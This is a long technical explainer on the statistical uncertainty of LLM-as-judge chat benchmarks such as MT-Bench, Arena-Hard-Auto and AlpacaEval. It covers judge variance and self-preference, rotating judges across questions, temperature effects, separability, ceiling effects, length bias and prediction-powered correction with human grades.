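The paper's "95%" margins, such as ±0.20 for Qwen when GPT-5.2 is the judge, look like mislabeled standard errors, but the appendix allows another explanation. Its comparison of ways to assign judges treats the 80 questions as fixed and omits the question term. If the printed margins do the same, they cover only new answers and new grades on the same questions. The answer and residual variances would then give Qwen a margin of at most ±0.29, and leaving out the judge's lasting disagreements could plausibly reduce that to ±0.20. Either way, the printed margins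 are about half as wide as a claim about other questions requires.

### Why a judge's offset matters less in a comparison

If a researcher picks one of the five judges at random, the judge term for GPT-5.2 is 0.339, and the other three terms add up to 0.016. The judge term makes up more than 94% of the variance for every model in the study. That percentage describes how much a single model's score would change with the judge. A leaderboard normally uses the same judge for every model, so it doesn't follow that 94% of the gap between two models is judge noise.

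The grades for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash show what cancels and what doesn't:

| Judge | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.71 | 9.88 | −0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.49 | 8.68 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.81 | 8.98 | −0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.91 | 8.02 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.67 | 8.20 | +0.47 |
| Average | 8.72 | 8.75 | −0.03 |

Gemini scores both its own answers and GPT-5.2's about 1.2 points higher than Claude does. That is a very large difference by MT-Bench standards, but it applies to both models, so GPT-5.2 trails Gemini by almost the same amount under either judge. When GPT-5.2 is the judge, it scores its own answers 0.18 points higher than Claude does and Gemini's 0.48 points lower. Because these shifts go in opposite directions, they change the gap between the models and put GPT-5.2 ahead.

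When GPT-5.2 is the judge, its own lead is 0.47, which exceeds even the unpaired threshold of 0.35. A typical single run judged by GPT-5.2 would therefore show a significant lead for GPT-5.2, although the four other judges all put Gemini ahead.

Stanford AIMS Lab gives a version of the variance formula for ranking models instead of measuring one model's level:

error variance = V_model×question / n + V_model×judge / K + V_residual / (n × K)

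A judge's general leniency cancels out of score differences because it affects all models equally. The model×judge variance, which measures how much a judge favors some models over others, remains, and only adding more judges can reduce it.

In the table above, picking one of the five judges at random adds a standard deviation of 0.58 to GPT-5.2's score and 0.66 to Gemini's, but only 0.25 to the gap between them. That is about twice the gap's standard error from all other sources, which is 0.12 at a correlation of 0.5. The judge adds a standard deviation of only 0.14 to the gap between Claude and Gemini, roughly as much as all other sources combined. The choice of judge therefore matters less for gaps than the 94% suggests, but it can still be the largest source of error.

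Which of the five models comes first depends on the judge. Three judges score Gemini highest, Llama scores Claude highest, and GPT-5.2 scores itself highest. Qwen's scores for the five models range only from 7.87 to 8.02. It gives its own answers and Gemini's the same score to two decimals, 8.02, while Claude gives Qwen's answers 5.99.

Judges agree more on some benchmarks than on others. On MindEval, which simulates mental health support sessions, four of the five judges produced the same ranking. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's detailed grading criteria, which leave less room for a judge's stylistic preferences.

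### Rotating the judges

A researcher can remove the average offset without collecting more grades by rotating the five judges through the questions. The first question goes to the first judge, the second to the second judge, and so on, returning to the first judge after the fifth. Each judge then grades 16 of the 80 questions, and because the five offsets add up to zero, they cancel in the average score. Zhu and colleagues call this method CyclicJudge.

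The table shows the typical distance between a model's score and its five-judge average over many questions, calculated from the published variances for one answer per question.

| Assignment of judges | Grades per answer | GPT-5.2 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random judge for all questions | 1 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| A random judge for each question | 1 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Rotation | 1 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
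| All five judges for all questions | 5 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Most of the benefit comes from using several judges rather than from rotating them. With five grades per question, rotation had 27–40% less variance than random assignment if the questions are treated as fixed. Including the variance from the questions shrinks that reduction to 8–14%.

Zhu and colleagues resampled their grades 5,000 times and counted how often a model other than Gemini, the full panel's winner, came first. When one randomly chosen judge graded everything, this happened about half the time, however many grades they used, because two of the five judges prefer another model and a third, Qwen, picks Gemini and itself about equally often. With 50 grades per question, another model came first in 6.7% of resamples under random assignment, 2.5% when all five judges graded every answer, and 0.2% under rotation.

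That 0.2% measures how reliably rotation reproduces the panel's ranking on these 80 questions, not whether Gemini is better. Gemini leads GPT-5.2 by 0.03, but the choice of questions alone gives that gap a standard error of about 0.08 if the two models' question effects have a correlation of 0.5. Another 80 questions could easily reverse the order, with or without rotation.

If a benchmark groups its questions by topic, assigning questions to judges in rotation could give some judges more of one topic than others, so Zhu and colleagues recommend shuffling the questions first. MT-Bench has ten questions per category, so each judge can get two random questions from every category. When two models are compared, the same judge should score both answers to a question. Otherwise, a difference in leniency between judges looks like a difference between the models on that question.

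A panel's average score also keeps any favoritism that the other judges don't offset. In the comparison above, the three judges that aren't contestants put Gemini ahead by 0.16 on average. Adding the two contestants as judges cuts the lead to 0.03, almost entirely because of how GPT-5.2 graded itself and Gemini.

Even a panel of outside judges can share errors. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) points out that judges with similar training data and stylistic preferences can agree for the same wrong reason. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, the majority verdict of 17 judges disagreed with the dataset's labels about 34% of the time. Averaging the panel's verdicts would not reveal shared errors, so human ratings are needed to detect them.

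### Repeated answers and MT-Bench's temperature settings

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing one. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At 0, the model always chooses the most probable token. At 1, it chooses tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce quite different answers.

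MT-Bench's standard settings vary by category:

| Category | Temperature for the answers |
|---|---|
| Writing, roleplay | 0.7 |
| Science, humanities | 0.1 |
| Extraction, reasoning, maths, coding | 0 |

On half of the 80 questions, a model therefore gives much the same answer every time. These include the maths and reasoning questions, where luck can change the score most. If a model would solve a maths problem in six out of ten attempts at temperature 1, at temperature 0 it will nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. Luck still affects the score, but repeating the run no longer reveals it. The standard error from a single run does include it, because luck adds to the variation between questions.

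Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, measured how much scores vary when models answer at temperature 1. Seven models answered every prompt in AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard 16 times. The standard deviation of a model's win rate across runs was 0.8 to 2.5 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.6 to 1.8 points on Arena-Hard. The gap between a model's best and worst runs was at least 2 points on both benchmarks and reached 8.6 points for Qwen2-7B on AlpacaEval 2. Someone who ran a benchmark 16 times and published only the best result could gain several points without changing the model. All the runs used the same prompts, so these figures leave out variation from the choice of prompts.

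The temperature setting can also change which model wins. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B beat Llama-3-8B by 23.7% to 23.5% at temperature 0, but Llama won by 18.4% to 16.1% on average at temperature 1. Setting the temperature to 0 to remove noise therefore also means measuring a different way of using the model.

### Grading the same answers again

Part of the residual is pure randomness, which a researcher can measure by giving a judge the same answers many times. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) did this with 29 tasks, each answered once by GPT-4o-mini and once by GPT-4o. Two OpenAI models compared each pair of answers 50 times and graded each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10, all at temperature 1.

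On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's majority verdict for the task. This rate varied widely between tasks. The median was only 4% with one judge and 6% with the other, but eight of the 29 tasks had rates above 20% with each judge. A single verdict matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time, and votes of 11 trials were needed to match it 95% of the time.

Some of these flips may not be random. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, and one judge significantly favored the answer shown first. A judge that always picked the first answer would be completely predictable, but its verdict would still flip about half the time.

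When the 50 grades for each answer were averaged, the two answers to a task typically differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Overall, neither judge's grades differed significantly between the two answers. Repeated grades of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60, so noise alone would produce average gaps of about 0.1 between equally good answers.

Yagubyan concludes that pairwise verdicts exaggerate differences that the grades hardly support. This explanation fits the tasks where the verdict kept changing. But where a judge picked the same answer nearly every time, it may have detected a small difference that a ten-point scale is too coarse to show. With only 29 tasks, the lack of significance is weak evidence that the answers were equally good.

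In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models each judge the same 761 pairs of MT-Bench conversations three times, choosing a winner or a tie. They measured each judge's consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.56 for Qwen3-32B, all below 0.8, the usual standard for good agreement.

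Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the pairs. If every pair were equally likely to flip and there were no ties, this would correspond to about 15% of single verdicts going against the majority, which is close to the 13.6% in the other study.

Flips partly cancel over a benchmark because some help one model and some help the other. With 100 questions and a flip rate of 13.6% on each, the judge's randomness would give the win rate a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points, while the full standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 5 points. Even if a quarter of the verdicts were unstable, the choice of questions would still be an important source of error.

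### Why temperature 0 doesn't solve the problem

MT-Bench already sets the judge's temperature to 0. This makes grades more consistent, but several studies found the grades still vary. In Yagubyan's tests, temperature 0 lowered the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Changes in the order of the answers could explain some of the remaining flips.

Lau avoided that complication by having judges grade one answer at a time. Each of the five models graded the same answers ten times at each temperature. At temperature 0, the variation in grades fell almost to zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash and clearly fell for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It hardly fell for the two Claude models, and for one of them it rose on one criterion. Tamba (2026) likewise argues in *Necessary but Not Sufficient* that controlling the temperature is not enough to make judges in safety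 tests reproducible.

The likely cause is rounding. A server processes many users' requests together, and the grouping can change the order of its calculations, which slightly changes the rounded results. If two tokens have almost the same probability, that change can decide which one the judge writes. MT-Bench's judge writes an explanation before its rating, so one different word early on can lead to a different argument and rating.

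Even a perfectly consistent judge can give incorrect grades. It may give an answer a 6 every time when no other judge does, and changing the temperature doesn't change this offset. Lau found that average grades hardly changed with temperature, although the judge models differed widely in strictness.

Temperature 0 might even make a judge slightly less accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this on summaries that either matched or contradicted an article. Their three judges were 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate at temperature 0 than in an average single sampled run. These drops are no larger than the normal variation between runs, so they are weak evidence of harm. A majority vote over three sampled runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

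### Why rerunning the judge understates the error

If a researcher has a judge grade the same 160 answers several times and reports the spread of the average scores as the margin of error, that margin includes only the judge's randomness. Yagubyan found a standard deviation of 0.60 for repeated grades, which would make the spread about 0.60 / √160 = 0.05. The table compares this with the spread from repeating more of the process, based on the MT-Bench variances.

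| What changes from run to run | GPT-5.2 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | about 0.05 | about 0.05 |
| Answers and grades | up to 0.09 | up to 0.15 |
| Questions, answers and grades | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Judge, questions, answers and grades | 0.60 | 0.99 |

A 95% interval based on regrading alone would be about ±0.09. For Qwen, an interval that narrow would contain the true value for this judge only about 35% of the time. At temperature 0, scores would vary less between regrades, so the interval would be even narrower, but the real error would be nearly the same.

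Averaging many regradings barely makes the score more precise. Even an unlimited number would lower Qwen's standard error only from 0.203 to 0.197, because the questions, the answers and the judge's lasting disagreements would stay the same. When a researcher can pay for more grades but can't add questions, Zhu and colleagues recommend collecting new answers and rotating the judges.

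## How well does MT-Bench separate models in practice?

MT-Bench separates strong chat models from weak ones, but usually not models of similar quality. In the main direct test, published in 2024, MT-Bench separated only 43 of 190 pairs of leading models, while AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto each separated more than 150. Most of this difference is probably real, although the study's method exaggerates it.

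### The direct test of 2024

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced Arena-Hard-Auto in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* and compared it with the older benchmarks on 20 leading models of April 2024, from GPT-4 Turbo down to Llama-2-70B-chat. For each benchmark, they bootstrapped the judge's results 100 times to get a 95% confidence interval for every model. They then calculated separability, the share of the 190 model pairs whose intervals don't overlap.

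They also measured how well each benchmark agreed with the human votes on Chatbot Arena. A pair of models scores 1 if the benchmark and the votes both separate the models and put them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate them. The agreement is the average score over the pairs.

| Benchmark | Pairs separated | Separability | Agreement, all English votes | Agreement, style-controlled votes |
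|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 43 | 22.6% | 26.6% | 30.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 158 | 83.2% | 82.5% | 83.8% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 166 | 87.4% | 90.9% | 94.4% |

The last column uses only votes on hard English prompts as its reference, adjusted for the effects of answer length and formatting. Adjusting Arena-Hard-Auto's own scores in the same way raised its agreement further, to 98.6%.

The agreement figures don't quite fit their definition. If an unseparated pair counts as 0, a benchmark's agreement can't exceed its separability, but MT-Bench's agreement is higher than its separability. Li and colleagues may have averaged over only the 163 pairs that the human votes separated. In that case, 43 correctly ordered pairs would give 26.4%, almost exactly the published figure. MT-Bench's agreement would then be low because it left so many of these pairs unseparated, and it would almost never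 have ordered the rest differently from the human votes.

### How far to trust the comparison

Requiring that two models' confidence intervals not overlap is stricter than a significance test, and it lowers MT-Bench's result most. If two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, a paired test requires only half as large a gap between them. If the 20 models' scores roughly follow a bell curve, halving the required gap would raise the share of pairs separated from 23% to about 55% on MT-Bench, and from 87% to about 94% on Arena-Hard-Auto. MT-Bench would still separate far fewer pairs, and these figures don't correct for making 190 comparisons.

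Arena-Hard-Auto's intervals also look too narrow. The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts on 500 prompts, and Li and colleagues apparently resampled the verdicts rather than the prompts. The two verdicts on a prompt are not independent, so resampling them separately understates the uncertainty. Claude 3 Opus, for example, has a win rate of 60.4% with a margin of ±2.5 points. Even 1,000 independent win-or-lose verdicts would give ±3.0, and 500 would give ±4.3. Ties reduce the variation, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

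This problem can't explain the whole contrast. The published leaderboard includes 16 of the 20 models, and about three quarters of their pairs would remain separated even if every interval were twice as wide. MT-Bench's intervals may also be too narrow. Li and colleagues list it as having 160 prompts, and if they resampled its 160 grades separately, the 22.6% figure is too high.

Li and colleagues were also promoting their own benchmark, as were Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024) in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, which applied the same measure to ten models. Their new benchmark separated 84.4% of the pairs, compared with 80% for Arena-Hard-Auto and 73.3% for AlpacaEval. Each team's own benchmark came first, though Raju and colleagues' benchmark led Arena-Hard-Auto by only two pairs out of 45. Raju and colleagues did not test MT-Bench, but their results support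 the finding that the larger benchmarks, Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval, separate most pairs.

### Size, prompts and grading format

Arena-Hard-Auto has more prompts than MT-Bench, selects them differently and uses pairwise comparison instead of grades. Because the benchmarks differ in all three ways, the 2024 comparison between them can't show how much each difference matters.

The number of questions matters a lot, but it probably doesn't fully explain the gap between MT-Bench and Arena-Hard-Auto. Under the bell-curve assumption, 500 questions like MT-Bench's would separate about 60% of the model pairs, compared with 87% for Arena-Hard-Auto.

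Li and colleagues tested the effect of prompt selection separately. They had GPT-4 Turbo check prompts from Chatbot Arena for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for problem-solving, then kept those with at least six and sampled them evenly across topics. They compared the resulting 500 prompts with two random sets of 500 from the same source, using one verdict per prompt. They repeated the test with 250 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

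| Prompts | Separability | Agreement with votes | Rank correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, selected (500) | 80.5% | 84.2% | 94.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, random (500) | 74.7% and 76.3% | 57.5% and 66.1% | 64.7% and 72.5% |
| WildChat, selected (250) | 86.7% | 88.6% | 91.5% |
| WildChat, random (250) | 75.6% | 36.4% | 45.5% |

With the same number of prompts, selection raised separability by 4 to 11 percentage points. Random prompts still separated about three quarters of the pairs, far more than MT-Bench did. The bell-curve calculation suggests that 80 random WildChat prompts would separate roughly half. The grading format therefore probably matters too, since grades can miss small differences. Confirming this would require testing both formats on the same questions.

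High separability doesn't make a ranking correct. The random WildChat set separated three quarters of the pairs, but it put many of them in the wrong order, and its ranking had a correlation of only 45.5% with the human one. Similarly, when Llama 3 70B replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Arena-Hard-Auto still separated 81.6% of pairs, but its agreement with the votes fell from 90.9% to 65.6%.

### How a good ranking can hide unreliable pairs

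MT-Bench has the opposite combination of strengths. It separated few pairs, but its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 89.9% with the human ranking, close to AlpacaEval's 91.9% and Arena-Hard-Auto's 93.2%. This measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Squaring d gives large errors much more weight than small ones. Suppose a benchmark correctly sorts 20 models into four groups of five but reverses the order within every group. Σd² is then 160 and the correlation is still 88%, although the benchmark gets every comparison within a group wrong.

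Kendall's rank correlation, which counts pairs, reveals more of these errors. MT-Bench's value of 64.2% means that it ordered 34 of the 190 pairs differently from the human votes, compared with 21 for AlpacaEval and 19 for Arena-Hard-Auto. If MT-Bench was right about all 43 pairs it separated, as its agreement suggests, then all 34 errors were among the other 147, and it ordered about 77% of those correctly. A gap too small to separate two models is still some evidence about which is better, though presumably weaker evidence for the closest pairs.

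Li and colleagues also calculated a Brier score, which penalizes confident errors. For each pair, the bootstrap gives a probability that one model is better, and the Brier score is the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome according to the votes (1 or 0). A correct prediction made with 90% confidence adds 0.01, a wrong one adds 0.81, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. MT-Bench scored 0.09, better than AlpacaEval's 0.11 but worse than Arena-Hard-Auto's 0.069. MT-Bench left more pairs undecided than AlpacaEval but made fewer confident errors. It also reversed fewer pairs relative to the style-controlled votes, 21 compared with AlpacaEval's 28.

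### The ceiling at 10

The models in the 2024 test are now old. Stronger models are harder to separate because, as grades approach the maximum of 10, the gaps between models shrink faster than the intervals do.

Suppose every good answer earns a 10, every failed one earns a 3, and each new model fails half as many of the 80 questions as the one before. Suppose also that the better model never fails a question the weaker one gets right, which makes the difference as easy as possible to detect.

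| Failures, weaker and better model | Scores | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 8 | 8.60 and 9.30 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 3.0 |
| 8 and 4 | 9.30 and 9.65 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| 4 and 2 | 9.65 and 9.83 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.4 |

Each step is the same relative improvement, but only the first is clearly significant. The second is barely significant under a paired t-test, which is unreliable when only four of the 80 differences are nonzero. The third is not significant.

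Real grades show this compression. The three strongest models in the data from Zhu and colleagues are 0.14 points apart, well below the threshold of about 0.25 for such models. When Gemini 3 Flash judges its own answers, it gives them an average of 9.88, so a model that scored a perfect 10 could beat it by only 0.12.

More demanding prompts can widen the gaps between models again. Li and colleagues sampled 50 prompts at each level of their seven-point quality scale and compared three pairs of models on them, including GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-chat. The stronger model's win rate tended to rise with the quality level.

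Loss of separation at the top is common across AI benchmarks. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score yet achieved. They studied 60 language-model benchmarks, not including MT-Bench, and measured saturation with an index:

saturation = exp(−R²)

R is the score gap between the best and fifth-best models, divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the top five models have very similar scores. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, a level Akhtar and colleagues class as high.

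That count probably overstates the problem, because the formula uses √n in place of n, the number of questions, to keep very large tests from dominating the results. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with 1,000 questions, has an index of 0.77, but its first and fifth models are 3.9 percentage points apart, which is about 2.9 ordinary standard errors and therefore significant. Akhtar and colleagues also found less saturation on larger benchmarks, but this is partly a result of the formula.

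They caution that judged scores need their own estimates of uncertainty. With the variances from Zhu and colleagues, the formula gives about 0.93 for the three strong models on MT-Bench, which is in the "very high" class. The ordinary paired test supports the same conclusion.

### What studies of training methods found

Papers on training methods mostly test smaller models, which score well below the ceiling. These models can still be hard to separate because the methods often produce similar ones.

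*A Teacher Is Worth A Million Instructions* (Kothari, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of a paper that repeated its MT-Bench runs. It compared ordinary training on example answers with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's word probabilities. The trained model had seven billion parameters, and the paper reports the average and standard deviation of five runs for each version. Ordinary training on random examples scored 5.77, and the best version of distillation scored 7.24. That gap of 1.47 is statistically significant whatever the individual grades were.

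A smaller gap in the same experiment is harder to interpret. Distillation from a larger teacher scored 7.24, and distillation from a teacher the same size as the student scored 7.05. The standard deviations across runs were 0.11 and 0.05, so the gap of 0.19 is about 3.6 standard errors if only variation between runs counts. But all the runs used the same 80 questions, so those standard deviations leave out the variation that comes from the choice of questions. If the grades varied like those of Qwen 2.5 7B, and the two models' grades had a correlation of 0.5, a gap between two five-run averages would have to be about 0.3 to be significant.

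Kothari and colleagues reported single scores without margins of error for their final models. An extra stage of training raised one model's score from 7.58 to 7.70 and a larger model's from 7.70 to 7.90. Both gains are well below the threshold of about 0.4 for a single run with grades like Qwen's.

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, October 2026) gives a more favorable picture of chat benchmarks. The study examined direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. At each of five model sizes, the researchers tried between 10 and 18 configurations, varying the learning rate and a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. They ranked the results on four chat benchmarks, including MT-Bench, and seven tests that don't need a judge.

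The chat benchmarks ranked the configurations fairly consistently. The average rank correlation between pairs of chat benchmarks was 0.47 to 0.84, depending on model size, compared with −0.10 to 0.27 for the seven other tests. Some of this difference is expected, because the other tests measure skills as different as mathematics and following formatting instructions.

These results are weak evidence about ordinary MT-Bench scores, because Mahadik and colleagues used the questions for pairwise comparison. The judge compared each trained model's answers with the same model's answers before DPO, which gave a win rate. The configurations also differed far more than the methods in a typical paper do. According to ratings fitted to the judge's verdicts, the best configuration at four billion parameters would beat the worst in about 84.5% of comparisons, and the worst configurations did worse than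 the starting model.

Mahadik and colleagues found that MT-Bench gave unstable rankings for the larger models. They had two judges evaluate the same answers, then compared the judges' rankings of nine configurations shared by all model sizes.

| Model size | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | Four chat benchmarks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | −0.17 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
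| 4 billion | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 8 billion | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 14 billion | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

With nine configurations, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.7 to be significant, so the MT-Bench rankings at the two largest sizes may agree only by chance. Combining the four benchmarks gave much more stable rankings at those sizes. Mahadik and colleagues recommend using several chat benchmarks instead of one to choose a configuration.

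Agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that a configuration is better. Mahadik and colleagues trained each configuration only once and tested the resulting model on all four benchmarks, so a lucky training run would tend to raise that configuration's results on all of them.

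## Can a significant difference still be wrong because of the judge?

Yes, because a significance test on a judge's grades shows whether the judge would probably favor the same model on other questions like these, not whether people would. If the judge prefers one model's answers for a reason people don't share, such as their length, that preference will produce a significant lead given enough questions. The remedy is to have people grade some of the answers too, but this usually makes the confidence interval much wider.

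### How a preference for length becomes a significant lead

Suppose people would grade model B 0.1 points higher than model A on average. A's answers are 150 words longer, and the judge adds 0.1 points for every 50 extra words. This gives A an extra 0.3 points, so with unlimited questions the judge would score A 0.2 points higher than B on average. The table assumes that the paired differences have a variance of 3.3, as they do for models like Qwen 2.5 7B.

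| Questions | 95% margin on the gap | Chance of a significant lead for A | Chance that the interval contains people's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | ±0.40 | 16% | 69% |
| 500 | ±0.16 | 69% | 4% |
| 2,000 | ±0.08 | over 99% | under 0.1% |

With 80 questions, the interval is wide enough to usually contain the right answer despite the judge's bias, but with 2,000 it is narrow and misses that answer. The standard error is correct in every row, but it describes only how precisely the test measures the judge's average opinion.

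This bias would not affect the gap between A and B if their answers were equally long. When the lengths differ, it can also hide a real improvement. Arawjo simulated a tool that writes feedback, with and without instructions to use plain language. The plain version was truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but its answers were shorter and the judge favored longer ones. The judge scored it 0.08 points lower, a statistical tie, even though the judge's agreement with human grades was 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

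### Why high agreement with people doesn't rule this out

Researchers often check a judge by having people grade a sample of the answers. If the two sets of grades agree closely, the researchers run their tests on the judge's grades alone. Arawjo tested this practice in simulations published in September 2026. The simulations generated scores for equally good systems, added various judge errors and counted how often ordinary tests found a significant difference, which should happen 5% of the time.

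On ratings from 1 to 5, the false positive rate was highest when agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". It returned to 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99. One agreement measure, quadratic-weighted kappa, is 1 for identical ratings and 0 for chance agreement, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. On continuous scores, the false positive rate rose steadily with the correlation between judge and human scores. For yes-or-no verdicts, better agreement lowered the rate, but it could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

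The paired t-test on raw judge scores gave false positives 15.4% of the time, averaged over all the scenarios with randomly chosen human ratings. This rate depends on the biases that Arawjo built in, which ranged up to 0.3 standard deviations, so it doesn't show how many published findings are false.

A judge that adds less random error to its grades can be more likely to produce a false significant difference, as a small calculation shows. Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good, people's grades have a standard deviation of 1.8, and the two models' human grades have a correlation of 0.5. Two judges each grade A's answers 0.15 points too high and B's 0.15 points too low, and differ only in how much random error they add to each grade.

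| | Precise judge | Noisy judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the random error | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Bias in the gap between models | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Agreement with people (weighted kappa) | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Chance of a false significant result, 500 questions | 88% | 31% |

Agreement depends mostly on the random errors, which are much larger than the bias. Removing the precise judge's bias would raise its agreement only from 0.907 to 0.910. But averaging over 500 questions removes most of the random error and none of the bias. The noisy judge produces fewer false findings because its random errors widen the standard error enough to hide the bias. The risk of a false finding finally falls when agreement is close to 1, probably because that leaves little room for errors of any kind.

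Arawjo also gives an example with real grades. Trained raters had graded 860 essays by US students learning English, and their grades didn't differ significantly between the four essay topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo had six language models grade the same essays and averaged their grades. This average did differ significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), even though its agreement with the human grades was 0.66 on a random sample of 30 essays per topic, which counts as "substantial". The models had overrated the essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06.

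That is a bias of 0.21 in the gap between the two topics. Rescaled to a 1–10 scale, it would be nearly half a point, more than many of the gaps papers report on MT-Bench. The example shows that even an average of six judges can have a bias this large, although it compares essays on different topics rather than answers from different chat models.

### How prediction-powered inference corrects the gap

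Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human grades to estimate the judge's average error, then subtracts that error from the judge's result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. For the gap between two chat models, it works like this:

1. The judge grades both models' answers to all the questions.
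2. The researcher picks some of the questions at random, and people grade both models' answers to those.
3. On these questions, the researcher subtracts people's gap from the judge's gap. The result estimates how much the judge exaggerates the lead.
4. The researcher subtracts this error from the judge's gap on all the questions.

As a formula:

corrected gap = judge's gap on all questions − (judge's gap on rated questions − people's gap on rated questions)

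Suppose a judge's scores put A ahead of B by 0.40 over 500 questions, and people also grade the answers to 25 of those questions. On those 25, A leads by 0.45 in the judge's scores but by 0.10 in the human scores, so the judge's scores overstate A's lead by about 0.35. The corrected lead over the 500 questions is 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05.

The standard error of the corrected gap has two parts:

standard error = √( V_error / n + V_judge / N )

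Here n is the number of questions that people graded and N is the number that the judge graded. V_judge is the variance of the judge's paired differences, and V_error is the variance of the judge's error in those differences. Assume that the judge's differences and people's differences both have a variance of 3.3 and that their correlation is 0.7. V_error is then 2 × (1 − 0.7) × 3.3, or 1.98, and the standard error is √(1.98 / 25 + 3.3 / 500) = 0.29. (The formula treats the 25 questions as separate from the 500, which makes little difference when people grade such a small share.)

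| Method | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only, 500 questions | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.56 |
| People only, 25 questions | 0.10 | −0.61 to 0.81 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.05 | −0.52 to 0.62 |

The corrected interval is more than three times as wide as the judge's original interval because 25 questions give only a rough estimate of the judge's error. The first term under the square root is 12 times the second, so grading more answers with the judge would barely narrow the interval. Subtracting 0.35 but keeping the judge's original margin of ±0.16 would wrongly treat the judge's error as exactly known.

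The 25 human ratings show only that the evidence for A's lead was much weaker than it appeared from the judge's interval. They don't prove that the judge was biased or that the two models are equally good, because the corrected interval also contains 0.40.

### Giving the judge less weight

The basic method's corrected interval can be wider than the interval from the human grades alone. This happens if the judge's paired differences and people's are equally variable and have a correlation below 0.5, because V_error is then larger than the variance of people's differences.

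Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem with a weight, λ:

corrected gap = people's gap on rated questions + λ × (judge's gap on all questions − judge's gap on rated questions)

A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human grades. Choosing the weight that makes the interval narrowest is called power tuning. When the judge's average covers all the questions, including the rated ones, this weight is the covariance between people's differences and the judge's differences, divided by the variance of the judge's differences. In the example it is 0.7, so the corrected gap is 0.10 + 0.7 × (0.40 − 0.45), or about 0.07, with an interval from −0.46 to 0.59.

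Another way to express the benefit is the number of human-rated questions that would give the same precision without a judge:

effective number = n / (1 − r² × (1 − n / N))

Here r is the correlation between people's differences and the judge's. With a correlation of 0.7, the 25 rated questions combined with the judge's grades give about as much precision as 47 rated questions would alone. An unlimited number of judge grades would raise this only to 49.

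The correlation in this formula is usually lower than the correlation between single grades. People and the judge agree on single grades partly because they give both models low grades on hard questions, and subtracting one model's grade from the other's removes that part of the agreement. For the precise judge above, the correlation with people is 0.91 for single grades and 0.85 for paired differences.

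### What the correction requires

People must grade a random sample of the questions. If they choose answers that look suspicious, the judge's error on those answers may differ from its average error. In Arawjo's simulations with non-random samples, the corrected paired t-test still had an average false positive rate of 5.4%, but the rate reached 22% in the worst scenario. Researchers also can't use the same questions to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then look more accurate on them than it is on the rest.

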